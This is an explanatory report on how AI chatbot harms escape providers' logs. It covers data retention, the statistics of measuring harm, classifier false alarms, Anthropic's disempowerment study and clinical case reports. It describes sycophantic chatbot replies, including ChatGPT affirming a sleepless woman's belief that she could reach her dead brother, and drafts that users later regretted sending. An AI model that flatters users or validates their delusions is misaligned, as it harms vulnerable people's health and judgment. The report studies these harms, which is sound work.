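# AI harms that providers' logs do not record, and the outside data needed to detect them

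## What can a provider see, and what happens outside its view?

Companies that run AI chatbots and similar systems keep provider logs, which record what users typed and what the system answered, along with times, account data, user ratings and the results of automatic checks. Companies search these logs for signs of harm and can learn a great deal about a conversation from them. But a user may act on an answer weeks later, a person's health may worsen over months, and someone who has never used a chatbot may be harmed. Detecting such harms requires outside data, which is information about harm collected anywhere other than in the provider's own logs, such as in hospital files, surveys or court registers.

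Many people could be harmed this way, even if few are. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). No more than a quarter used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support.

### The contents of a log

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data the company collects when someone uses its Gemini chatbot. These include prompts, uploaded files and photos, recordings of live voice sessions, feedback, and everything Gemini generates in reply. Google also collects device and browser identifiers, crash data, subscription details and the user's general location. It can collect contacts and call logs on a phone, and search history if the user connects other Google services. The listed data would include a diagnosis or discharge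 letter only if the user types it in, uploads it or connects an app that holds it.

Logs of business use are narrower. When other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software through a programming interface (API), OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs of that traffic. These may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited or dangerous use.

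### From the prompt to the hospital

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. On the evening of 2 March he asks a chatbot whether the tablets are causing the bruises on his arms. The chatbot replies that bruising is a common side effect, that stopping the drug raises the risk of stroke, and that he should speak to his doctor. He writes back that his doctor has no appointments for three weeks and asks whether a short break would be so bad. The second answer is less firm and mentions that doctors sometimes pause the drug before an operation. He gives it a thumbs-up and closes the app at 9.14 p.m.

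The provider's record ends there. On 4 March he stops taking the tablets. He tells nobody, and the bruises fade. On 8 April he has a stroke at home and an ambulance takes him to hospital, where a doctor writes in his file that he stopped taking his blood thinner in early March. Nobody asks him why, so the file contains no mention of a chatbot. The provider has a record of the conversation and the hospital has a record of the stroke, but neither has any reason to contact the other.

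If he went back to the chat in May and described the stroke, the log would contain his account of it, but the provider would have nothing to check it against. If he never went back, the provider could not distinguish him from a user whose bruises had cleared up or who had moved to another chatbot. The transcript also doesn't show how much the answer contributed to his decision to stop. He may have decided before he opened the app, or a neighbour may have told him the same thing the next morning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this limited understanding of what users intend and perceive among the gaps in current monitoring.

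### When the conversation itself is missing

The exchange of 2 March may no longer exist by the time anyone looks for it. How long it lasts depends on the provider and on settings the user may never have thought about. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice give the current terms for consumer accounts. The last column shows how these terms apply to the invented case, assuming the man deleted nothing himself.

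| Terms of | Type of chat | How long it stays with the account | Still there on 8 April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, saved | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, temporary | Up to 30 days | No |
| Anthropic | Claude, saved | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| Google | Gemini, default setting | 18 months, unless the user deletes it sooner | Yes |
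| Google | Gemini, temporary or with activity saving off | 72 hours | No |

The exceptions to these periods depend on how a chat looked at the time, and hardly at all on what happened afterward. Anthropic may keep a chat for two years, and the chat's safety scores for seven, if automated systems flag it as a breach of the usage policy. A question about bruises does not breach that policy. On Claude, the man's thumbs-up would also have led Anthropic to keep the data associated with it for five years. Other copies that are kept for years are no longer linked to a person. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user agrees to their use for training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Researchers could learn from such copies what people ask about blood thinners, but could not link any of those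 people to a hospital record.

Courts can override providers' data retention policies. During the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer chats and API content indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

Providers hold less information about business use. If the man had asked his question in a pharmacy chain's app that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have received the request from the pharmacy, and perhaps only the pharmacy would have known who he was. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for API traffic, with exceptions for policy enforcement and legal duties. Some customers negotiate contracts without any retention. For them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the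 company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, so any remaining record is the customer's. For work and school Gemini accounts, the organisation's administrator controls the retention settings.

Providers think that keeping no records makes their systems less safe, because some misuse shows only across many requests. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an automated system that examines related interactions together and passes on to the company only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule that business users of its strongest models accept 30 days of retention. The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still gives 30 days as the default minimum, but eligible customers can get zero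 retention for a limited time. Meanwhile, Anthropic is introducing a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. The difference hardly matters for the man with the bruises, because both companies designed these safeguards to catch misuse, and his stroke came five weeks after his question, which is longer than 30 days.

One person's history may also be spread across several companies. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* gives the share of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. The shares add up to 116%, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average chatbot user uses more than two. The man might have asked one chatbot about bruises and another about skipping tablets, and neither log would contain the whole sequence. Similarly, participants in NIST's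 workshops complained that staff take some queries to personal accounts, which their employer can't see. Conversely, when a couple or a family shares an account, the log merges several people into one.

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, may have no provider log. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes two cases. If an application developer runs the model on servers rented from a cloud company, some host still receives and processes the usage data. If people run it on their own hardware, the hosts are small and dispersed, so usage data is hard to collect at scale.

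### Five things that a measurement needs

Even a complete transcript would not be enough to measure a harm, which requires an exposure, an outcome, a link, a denominator and a counterfactual. The exposure is the contact with an AI system or its output that an investigator suspects contributed to the harm, here the exchange of 2 March. The outcome is what happened afterwards, here the stroke. The link is evidence that ties this exposure to this outcome in the same person. The denominator is the number of people or uses among which the counted harms occurred, which investigators need to calculate a rate. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from a comparison group, and the choice of group can determine the result.

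Suppose that 10,000 people on the same blood thinner ask a chatbot about side effects, and 60 of them have a stroke within a year. People on blood thinners sometimes have strokes whether or not they ask a chatbot, so the 60 strokes need to be compared with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of the suspected cause. If 40 strokes occur among 10,000 similar patients who never asked a chatbot, the excess is 20.

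Even those 20 may have nothing to do with the chatbot. A confounder is a third factor that influences both AI use and the outcome, so it can make AI use appear to cause the outcome. Suppose some patients in both groups were skipping doses before the year began. Skipping doses raises their risk of stroke, and they are more likely to ask the chatbot because they worry about side effects.

| | Already skipping doses | Taking every dose | All patients |
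|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot | 50 strokes among 5,000 (1%) | 10 among 5,000 (0.2%) | 60 among 10,000 |
| Never asked | 25 strokes among 2,500 (1%) | 15 among 7,500 (0.2%) | 40 among 10,000 |

Within each column, people who asked the chatbot had the same stroke risk as people who did not. The overall rates differ only because half of those who asked were skipping doses, compared with a quarter of the others. The chatbot added no strokes. Without it, the 10,000 people who asked would still have had 60 strokes, not 40.

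The reasoning depends on whether patients started skipping doses before or after they asked the chatbot. If they had started because of what it told them, skipping would be part of how the harm happened, and splitting the table by whether patients skipped doses would hide a real effect. A provider's log can show when a patient asked the question, but an investigator needs the patient or the pharmacy to learn when the first dose was missed.

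Of the five, provider logs usually supply the exposure and part of the denominator. A provider can count the conversations about blood thinners on its service, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published log-based estimates of how often worrying conversations occur. But such a count covers only one company's service, and the number of accounts can differ from the number of people. It also leaves out patients who never asked, who are needed for any comparison. A population survey like Pew's can supply some of the missing data because it also reaches people who don't use chatbots.

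The outcome, the link and most of the evidence for the counterfactual normally have to come from outside the provider. A provider can produce some of the counterfactual evidence itself by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model, which makes the comparison between versions fair. Without outside data, though, it can compare only what the two groups go on to do in the app.

### Kinds of consequence and sources of evidence

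The stroke followed from a later decision, which a user makes after reading an answer and usually out of the provider's sight. Gradual deterioration is a decline in a user's mental health, independence or skill over months, perhaps without a single conversation that looks alarming. Effects on third parties fall on people who took no part in the interaction, such as a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude image of her. Copied outputs cause harm after someone moves them into another document or system, as when a lawyer files a brief with invented precedents or a programmer ships generated code with a security flaw.

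The main outside sources have different strengths.

- Case reports, in which clinicians publish one patient's history, findings, treatment and course, can bring to light a harm that nobody had thought to look for.
- Medical records contain diagnoses and dates for large numbers of patients, and now and then a note about AI use.
- Surveys reach people who never complained to a provider, including relatives and people who use no AI at all.
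- Cohort studies follow a defined group over time and compare outcomes between its more and less exposed members.
- Trials assign people to use an AI system or not at random, which makes the comparison group a good stand-in for the counterfactual.
- Audits check a system, or a sample of its outputs, against an independent standard.
- Official registers, such as those of court decisions or software vulnerabilities, contain outcomes that an authority collected for its own purposes.

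### How official and academic work divides the field

In October 2024 Stein and colleagues sorted the information available about an AI system after its release into three types. Model integration and usage information covers which applications and industries have adopted a model, and it usually comes from the companies that host models. Application usage information covers how people use a product in context, and it includes logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, including near-misses, and it comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and indicators such as employment rates. Under this scheme, the man's chat is application usage information and his stroke is impact information. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to connect the three types so that analysts could trace effects back to use.

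*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses almost the same scheme to divide monitoring data, and adds that better analysis of impacts and incidents will take sustained funding and collaboration between disciplines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) defines monitoring as the systematic collection of operational and contextual data that organisations can use to detect an incident and understand its root causes. That definition suits a malfunction better than it suits the stroke, because no organisation has the data to recognise that the stroke was an incident.

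Existing tools tend to draw on either a provider's logs or outside reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes public databases that collect individual incidents from outside submissions or news reports, and contrasts them with Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping Claude transcripts by topic. Clio can find unanticipated patterns of use, but only in conversations with Claude. The databases cover many systems, but one participant in NIST's workshops objected that what counts as an incident depends heavily on news coverage.

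In the NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers to identify six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They limit the subject, "for tractability", to an AI system and its "immediate interacting components", and exclude societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. That limit is reasonable for a document about monitoring systems, but it leaves a hospital admission five weeks after a chat outside the definition, or at best on its edge, because even the large-scale impacts category covers properties of the system that have wide effects rather than the effects themselves.

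Several of the gaps and barriers the report lists come from limits on what a provider can see. Reliable labels for whether an output was right are often late, expensive or never available. Clio's developers caution that no one can observe the full effects of AI on society from chat data. Incident logs can miss a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be undetectable in any one of them. If a chatbot caused 20 extra strokes among 10,000 patients scattered across a country, few hospitals would see more than one, and each would look like an ordinary stroke.

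## How much harm can be inferred from conversation logs alone?

For some harms, a log is the best record. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts she had not shared with her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Interviews with them would not have revealed those thoughts.

Logs also preserve the exact words of both sides. A patient who tells a doctor in May what a chatbot advised in March may misremember it, or reinterpret it in light of what has happened since. Providers can also search far more conversations than any clinic could collect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published in January, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

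Logs are most useful for measuring the system's own behaviour. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, meaning that it agreed with or flattered the user at the expense of accuracy. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and it rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. Nobody could have located the weakness this precisely without access to the logs. Anthropic wrote training examples based on these patterns, and in tests its next model was sycophantic half as often when giving relationship advice, though the company cannot say how much of the drop came from the new examples.

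### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column applies its percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users that month.

| Signs in the chat | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
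| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show signs of more than one kind, so the rows cannot be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

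OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, although its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million by February. More recent figures mostly describe how well models respond. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI has also released MentalHealthBench, a test set of 1,215 synthetic conversations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the mix of topics in the test set does not match the mix in ChatGPT conversations, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people are in distress.

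OpenAI's October 2025 post also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Random yes-or-no judgments would agree half the time. The figure measures agreement about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI gives no equivalent for how often clinicians would agree that a user was showing signs of psychosis.

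### Rare cases and false alarms

In a footnote, OpenAI warns of a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged). OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful number of rare cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

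The effect is large at the rates OpenAI reports. Suppose 700 of a million users (7 in 10,000) really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with 90% sensitivity (also called recall) would find 630 of them and miss 70. If its specificity is 99.9%, it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Only 39% of its 1,629 flags would be right. The next table shows the results for slightly lower and higher specificities.

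| Specificity | True cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A provider that counted flags at 99.9% specificity would report 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. If it knew its error rates exactly, it could recover the true count of 700 by subtracting the 999 expected false alarms and dividing the remaining 630 by 0.9. But a small error in the assumed specificity would change the result greatly. If the specificity were really 99.85%, the same 1,629 flags would imply only about 140 true cases.

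Measuring specificity this precisely requires reading many chats. Reviewers who checked the chats of 10,000 users without symptoms would expect to find ten false alarms, but they could easily find 5 or 16 by chance and estimate the specificity at 99.95% or 99.84%. Missed cases are even harder to find, because the 70 in this example are scattered among 998,371 unflagged users, about one in 14,000. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its classifiers, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the 0.07% might be.

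A classifier's flags are much more likely to be correct when the thing it looks for is common. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) used automated labels to pick out 332 mental health conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health. Measured against human review, the labels had 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity. But about one HealthBench conversation in 15 was about mental health, and a topic is easier to recognise than a symptom. Even the imaginary classifier above, with its 99.9% specificity, would have about 98% of its flags correct at that frequency.

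Inferring harm from logs also depends on what the provider chooses to flag. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude's consumer app that detects possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a chat, a banner with helplines appears. This is sensible for a banner, because showing one to a novelist does little harm, but a count of the flags would include novelists as well as people in danger.

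### Why a perfect classifier would still not measure harm

Even without any errors, these counts would measure the distress people express in chat, not how much of it the chatbot caused. Suppose a perfect classifier finds signs of psychosis in 700 users per million. All 700 might have been ill before they used the chatbot, and it persuaded 100 of them to see a doctor. Or 600 might have been ill already, and the chatbot drew another 100 into delusions. The count is the same, though the chatbot did good in the first case and serious harm in the second. As with the strokes, an investigator would need dates and a comparison group to tell the two cases apart.

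A weekly share is also hard to compare with medical statistics. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis each week, the share over a year could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. A provider could narrow this range by following accounts over time, but OpenAI's estimates cover only users active in a given week.

Better replies are also not enough to show that users came to less harm. OpenAI estimated that, in difficult mental health conversations, an update to GPT-5 cut the responses that fell short of the company's own standards by 65%. That is good evidence that the model changed, but finding out whether fewer users were hospitalized would require information about the users.

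Providers have tried to measure users' feelings from logs. In 2025 Anthropic found that people's tone typically became more positive during coaching, counselling and companionship chats with Claude, and took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. The evidence is weak because the measurement stops when the chat does. Tone may also improve when a chatbot reinforces a harmful belief, as when a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him sounds relieved that the chatbot agrees.

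Anthropic was more cautious in its later study of personal guidance. It found that 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, but acknowledged that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or what they did afterwards.

### Potential and actual harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues went further than most in looking for consequences in conversation logs. They wanted to measure "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They call the corresponding effects of a conversation reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion.

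A transcript rarely contains enough to establish any of these. If a woman asks Claude to write a break-up message and sends it unchanged, the message may be exactly what she wanted to say or something she would never have written herself. The log does not record her values, so a reader cannot tell which. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower the user. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment that does occur "actualized".

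Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from following anyone from one conversation to the next, and no person read the chats. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233 of the 1.5 million. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the disempowerment had happened. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

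| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of actual action distortion were slightly more common than severe potential for it because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

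### What counted as evidence of action

The evidence that something had happened came from what users typed later in the same conversation. In cases of action distortion, users said they had sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and then expressed regret. Many of these messages went to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. In one group of about 50 cases, users described being blocked or rejected, or said a conflict had got worse. They made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though the wording is illustrative because the researchers' tool paraphrases chats to protect privacy.

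The signs of reality distortion were users' statements that they had adopted a belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", and sometimes reports that they had acted on it. Users said they had filed documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed no regret and went on believing.

These accounts of consequences are valuable because they come from the people involved, often minutes or hours after the event, but nobody checked them. An automated grader can flag a story about aliens as probably false, but it cannot check whether a user's former partner was abusive. Regret also doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm, since someone may regret a message that they would have sent in much the same words without help.

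The rates also depend on classifiers that had little testing. To check the ratings of disempowerment potential, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The classifiers for actual disempowerment were tested less because positive examples were so rare. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of cases, and argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have flagged many more conversations. That argument is reasonable, but many of the positives could still be false. The study found about 270 conversations with signs of actual action distortion, and about 13,000 with moderate or severe potential for it. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,000, about 130 of the 270 would be false positives.

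For this reason, the rates may not be the lower bound that the researchers think likely. As they point out, the count misses people who never mention a bad outcome. But false alarms inflate it, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without outside data.

The rates for Claude also don't carry over to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different people. Claude is also a fairly small service. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites estimates of 18 to 30 million Claude users, compared with more than 900 million a week for ChatGPT.

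Letting outsiders run the analysis helps with some of these problems. In spring 2026 Anthropic allowed research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to use its tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own research questions and could publish findings that the company disliked. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. According to Anthropic, a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the chats. The researchers practised on public chats first, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Even well-worded questions could only cover what was in the conversations.

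### Ratings as a measure of harm

User ratings could be a simpler way to find harmful conversations if people give bad advice a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, comparing the share of thumbs-up ratings in risky conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
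|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Users rated risky conversations higher than ordinary ones, and in two of the three categories their ratings fell once something seemed to have gone wrong. The drop for actions is partly a product of the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used. A user who wrote "you made me do stupid things" and then clicked thumbs-down was therefore counted in both measures for the same complaint. The drop for value judgments deserves little weight, because the researchers found no such cases in their main sample and had no confirmed examples to test that classifier on.

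In the reality distortion cases, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more highly than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A provider that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find harm would miss these users. It would also have missed the man in the invented stroke case, who gave a thumbs-up to the answer he read two days before he stopped taking his blood thinner.

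High ratings for risky conversations could also affect how companies train their models, because many use a preference model, a program that learns from human judgments which answers people prefer. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Although the raw ratings were biased towards such answers, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

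Ratings are even harder to interpret over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited period, Sharma and colleagues also used the rated conversations to look for a trend. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but they could not separate several possible explanations. The increase may be real, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also raise the share of risky chats by reducing other complaints. If 50 of 1,000 rated chats are risky and 500 complaints about faulty code then disappear, the risky share rises from 5% to 10% although the number of risky chats is still 50.

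### Users who come back

The outcomes that appear in logs are mostly those that happen soon after the conversation. Someone who messages a former partner may get an angry reply within minutes, and is then likely to return to the same chat to ask what to say next. Users also report confrontations, break-ups and sometimes financial losses. A stroke five weeks later is much less likely to appear, as is a gradual loss of confidence that the user has not noticed.

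People who return to express regret are also unusual in being well enough to type, realising that something went wrong, and connecting it with the chatbot. They are still using it, whereas someone who was badly hurt by its advice may have deleted the app. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, they also had to return to the same conversation, because a complaint in a new chat would not have been linked to the original advice. The people who received the messages are missing from the logs unless the user describes how they reacted.

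This selection can also distort comparisons between users. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual disempowerment were more common among people who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Such people may be more easily harmed, but they may also be more likely to come back and tell Claude what happened, which would produce the same pattern even if they were harmed no more than anyone else.

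Complaints in a log can give a misleading picture of how common each harm is. In a made-up example, 600 of 1,000 people who follow bad advice send a message they regret, and the other 400 stop taking a medicine and become ill. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second return to the chat to say so, the log contains 60 complaints about messages and 4 about medicines. Medical harm accounts for 40% of the cases but only 6% of the complaints. The provider cannot correct for this because it cannot tell from the log what share of each group came back. To find out, researchers have to reach the people who did not return, for example through trials that follow users after they receive advice, or by asking people to donate their chat logs and describe what happened next.

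## What do clinical case reports reveal about psychiatric and medical harm from chatbots?

Doctors sometimes treat people who never returned to the chat, and learn about the chatbot from the patient, a relative or a member of staff. The doctor takes a history, orders tests and considers other causes. If the case seems instructive, the doctor asks for the patient's consent and writes a case report, which other specialists usually review before a journal publishes it. A report on one patient cannot show how common a harm is, but it often includes the diagnosis, treatment and recovery, which the provider's log lacks.

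### Medical advice followed at home

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no medical or psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered him, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Blood tests showed too much chloride, but the other results did not fit an ordinary excess. After consulting poison specialists, his doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromide is chemically similar to chloride, and standard tests can mistake it for chloride. Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the hospital held him against his will and gave him an antipsychotic.

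As the patient improved, he explained that he had studied nutrition in college and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months in place of table salt, which is sodium chloride. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off the antipsychotic before he left, and was still stable two weeks later.

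The poisoning is beyond reasonable doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because Eichenberger and colleagues never had access to the conversation. The man recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, though they think the answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but nobody knows what he typed or whether he mentioned that he meant to eat the substitute. Some retellings omit this uncertainty. Live Science's column *Diagnostic dilemma*, for example, states without qualification that the chatbot suggested the swap.

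In the case report, the doctors suspected bromide before the man explained himself, although Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that the laboratory results pointed to bromism only after his exposure became known. The doctors could detect the bromide with blood tests, but they needed the patient to tell them that a chatbot was involved. OpenAI may have had the conversation, but it could not have known that he ordered or ate the chemical. When a reporter asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

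In a Swiss case, the harm was a delayed diagnosis. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had bouts of double vision after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed the procedure told him the symptoms were harmless but that he should see a general practitioner or go to hospital if they came back. When they did, he already suspected a stroke and hoped ChatGPT would give him a milder explanation. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was, that he should inform his doctor, and that such disturbances usually pass.

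He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. Doctors at the hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of blood flow to part of the brain that is often a warning sign of a stroke. He went home two days later with no symptoms.

Because the patient shared his chat, Saenger and colleagues could compare his question with a more direct one. When they asked whether the disturbances could be a stroke, ChatGPT advised against delaying medical care. The man's question had not mentioned a stroke or said that he had symptoms at that moment. To a provider, the exchange would have looked like a reasonable answer to a general question. The report's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which is more than the evidence supports, because his doctor had already reassured him and he was looking for a reason to stay at home.

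Both men used early versions of ChatGPT, and newer models may do better on such questions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, argues that the risk depends on the task and the model. It cites a test of 25 patient questions about haemorrhoids in which no model gave directly harmful advice. Case reports are unlikely to show such progress because doctors rarely write up patients who got good advice and stayed well.

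### Østergaard's hypothesis and his call for cases

In August 2023, before any cases had been published, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might cause delusions (fixed false beliefs) in people prone to psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions or hallucinations. Østergaard argued that a chatbot feels like a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might feed delusions. He had no real cases to describe, so he invented examples, including a patient who had stayed up all night with a chatbot and emailed Al Gore a plan to save the planet. Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?* how speculative the warning sounded at the time.

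Østergaard later put more weight on sycophancy. A user mentions a slightly odd idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stranger one. Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) extends the hypothesis to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. A chatbot might lift the user's mood further, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage sexual pursuits, or keep the user awake. To try this out, he pretended to be at least mildly manic in a chat with ChatGPT. The chatbot named and promoted his imaginary cryptocurrency, whose value would follow the planets. He admitted that he might have steered the chatbot, and because he was only playing a patient, the chat cannot show how the same replies would affect a real one.

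By July 2025 users and relatives were writing to Østergaard, and newspapers were reporting on people who had become delusional. In response he proposed a research programme in an editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025). According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, clinicians would publish case reports with their patients' consent, researchers would interview patients about their experiences, and experiments would measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they used chatbots. He wanted case reports because journalists cannot examine a patient or judge how the symptoms relate to the chatbot. He was "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions, but added that his personal opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it.

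### Delusions that developed in conversation

The most detailed early case comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

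After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to "unlock" more. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it reassured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that she could communicate with her brother.

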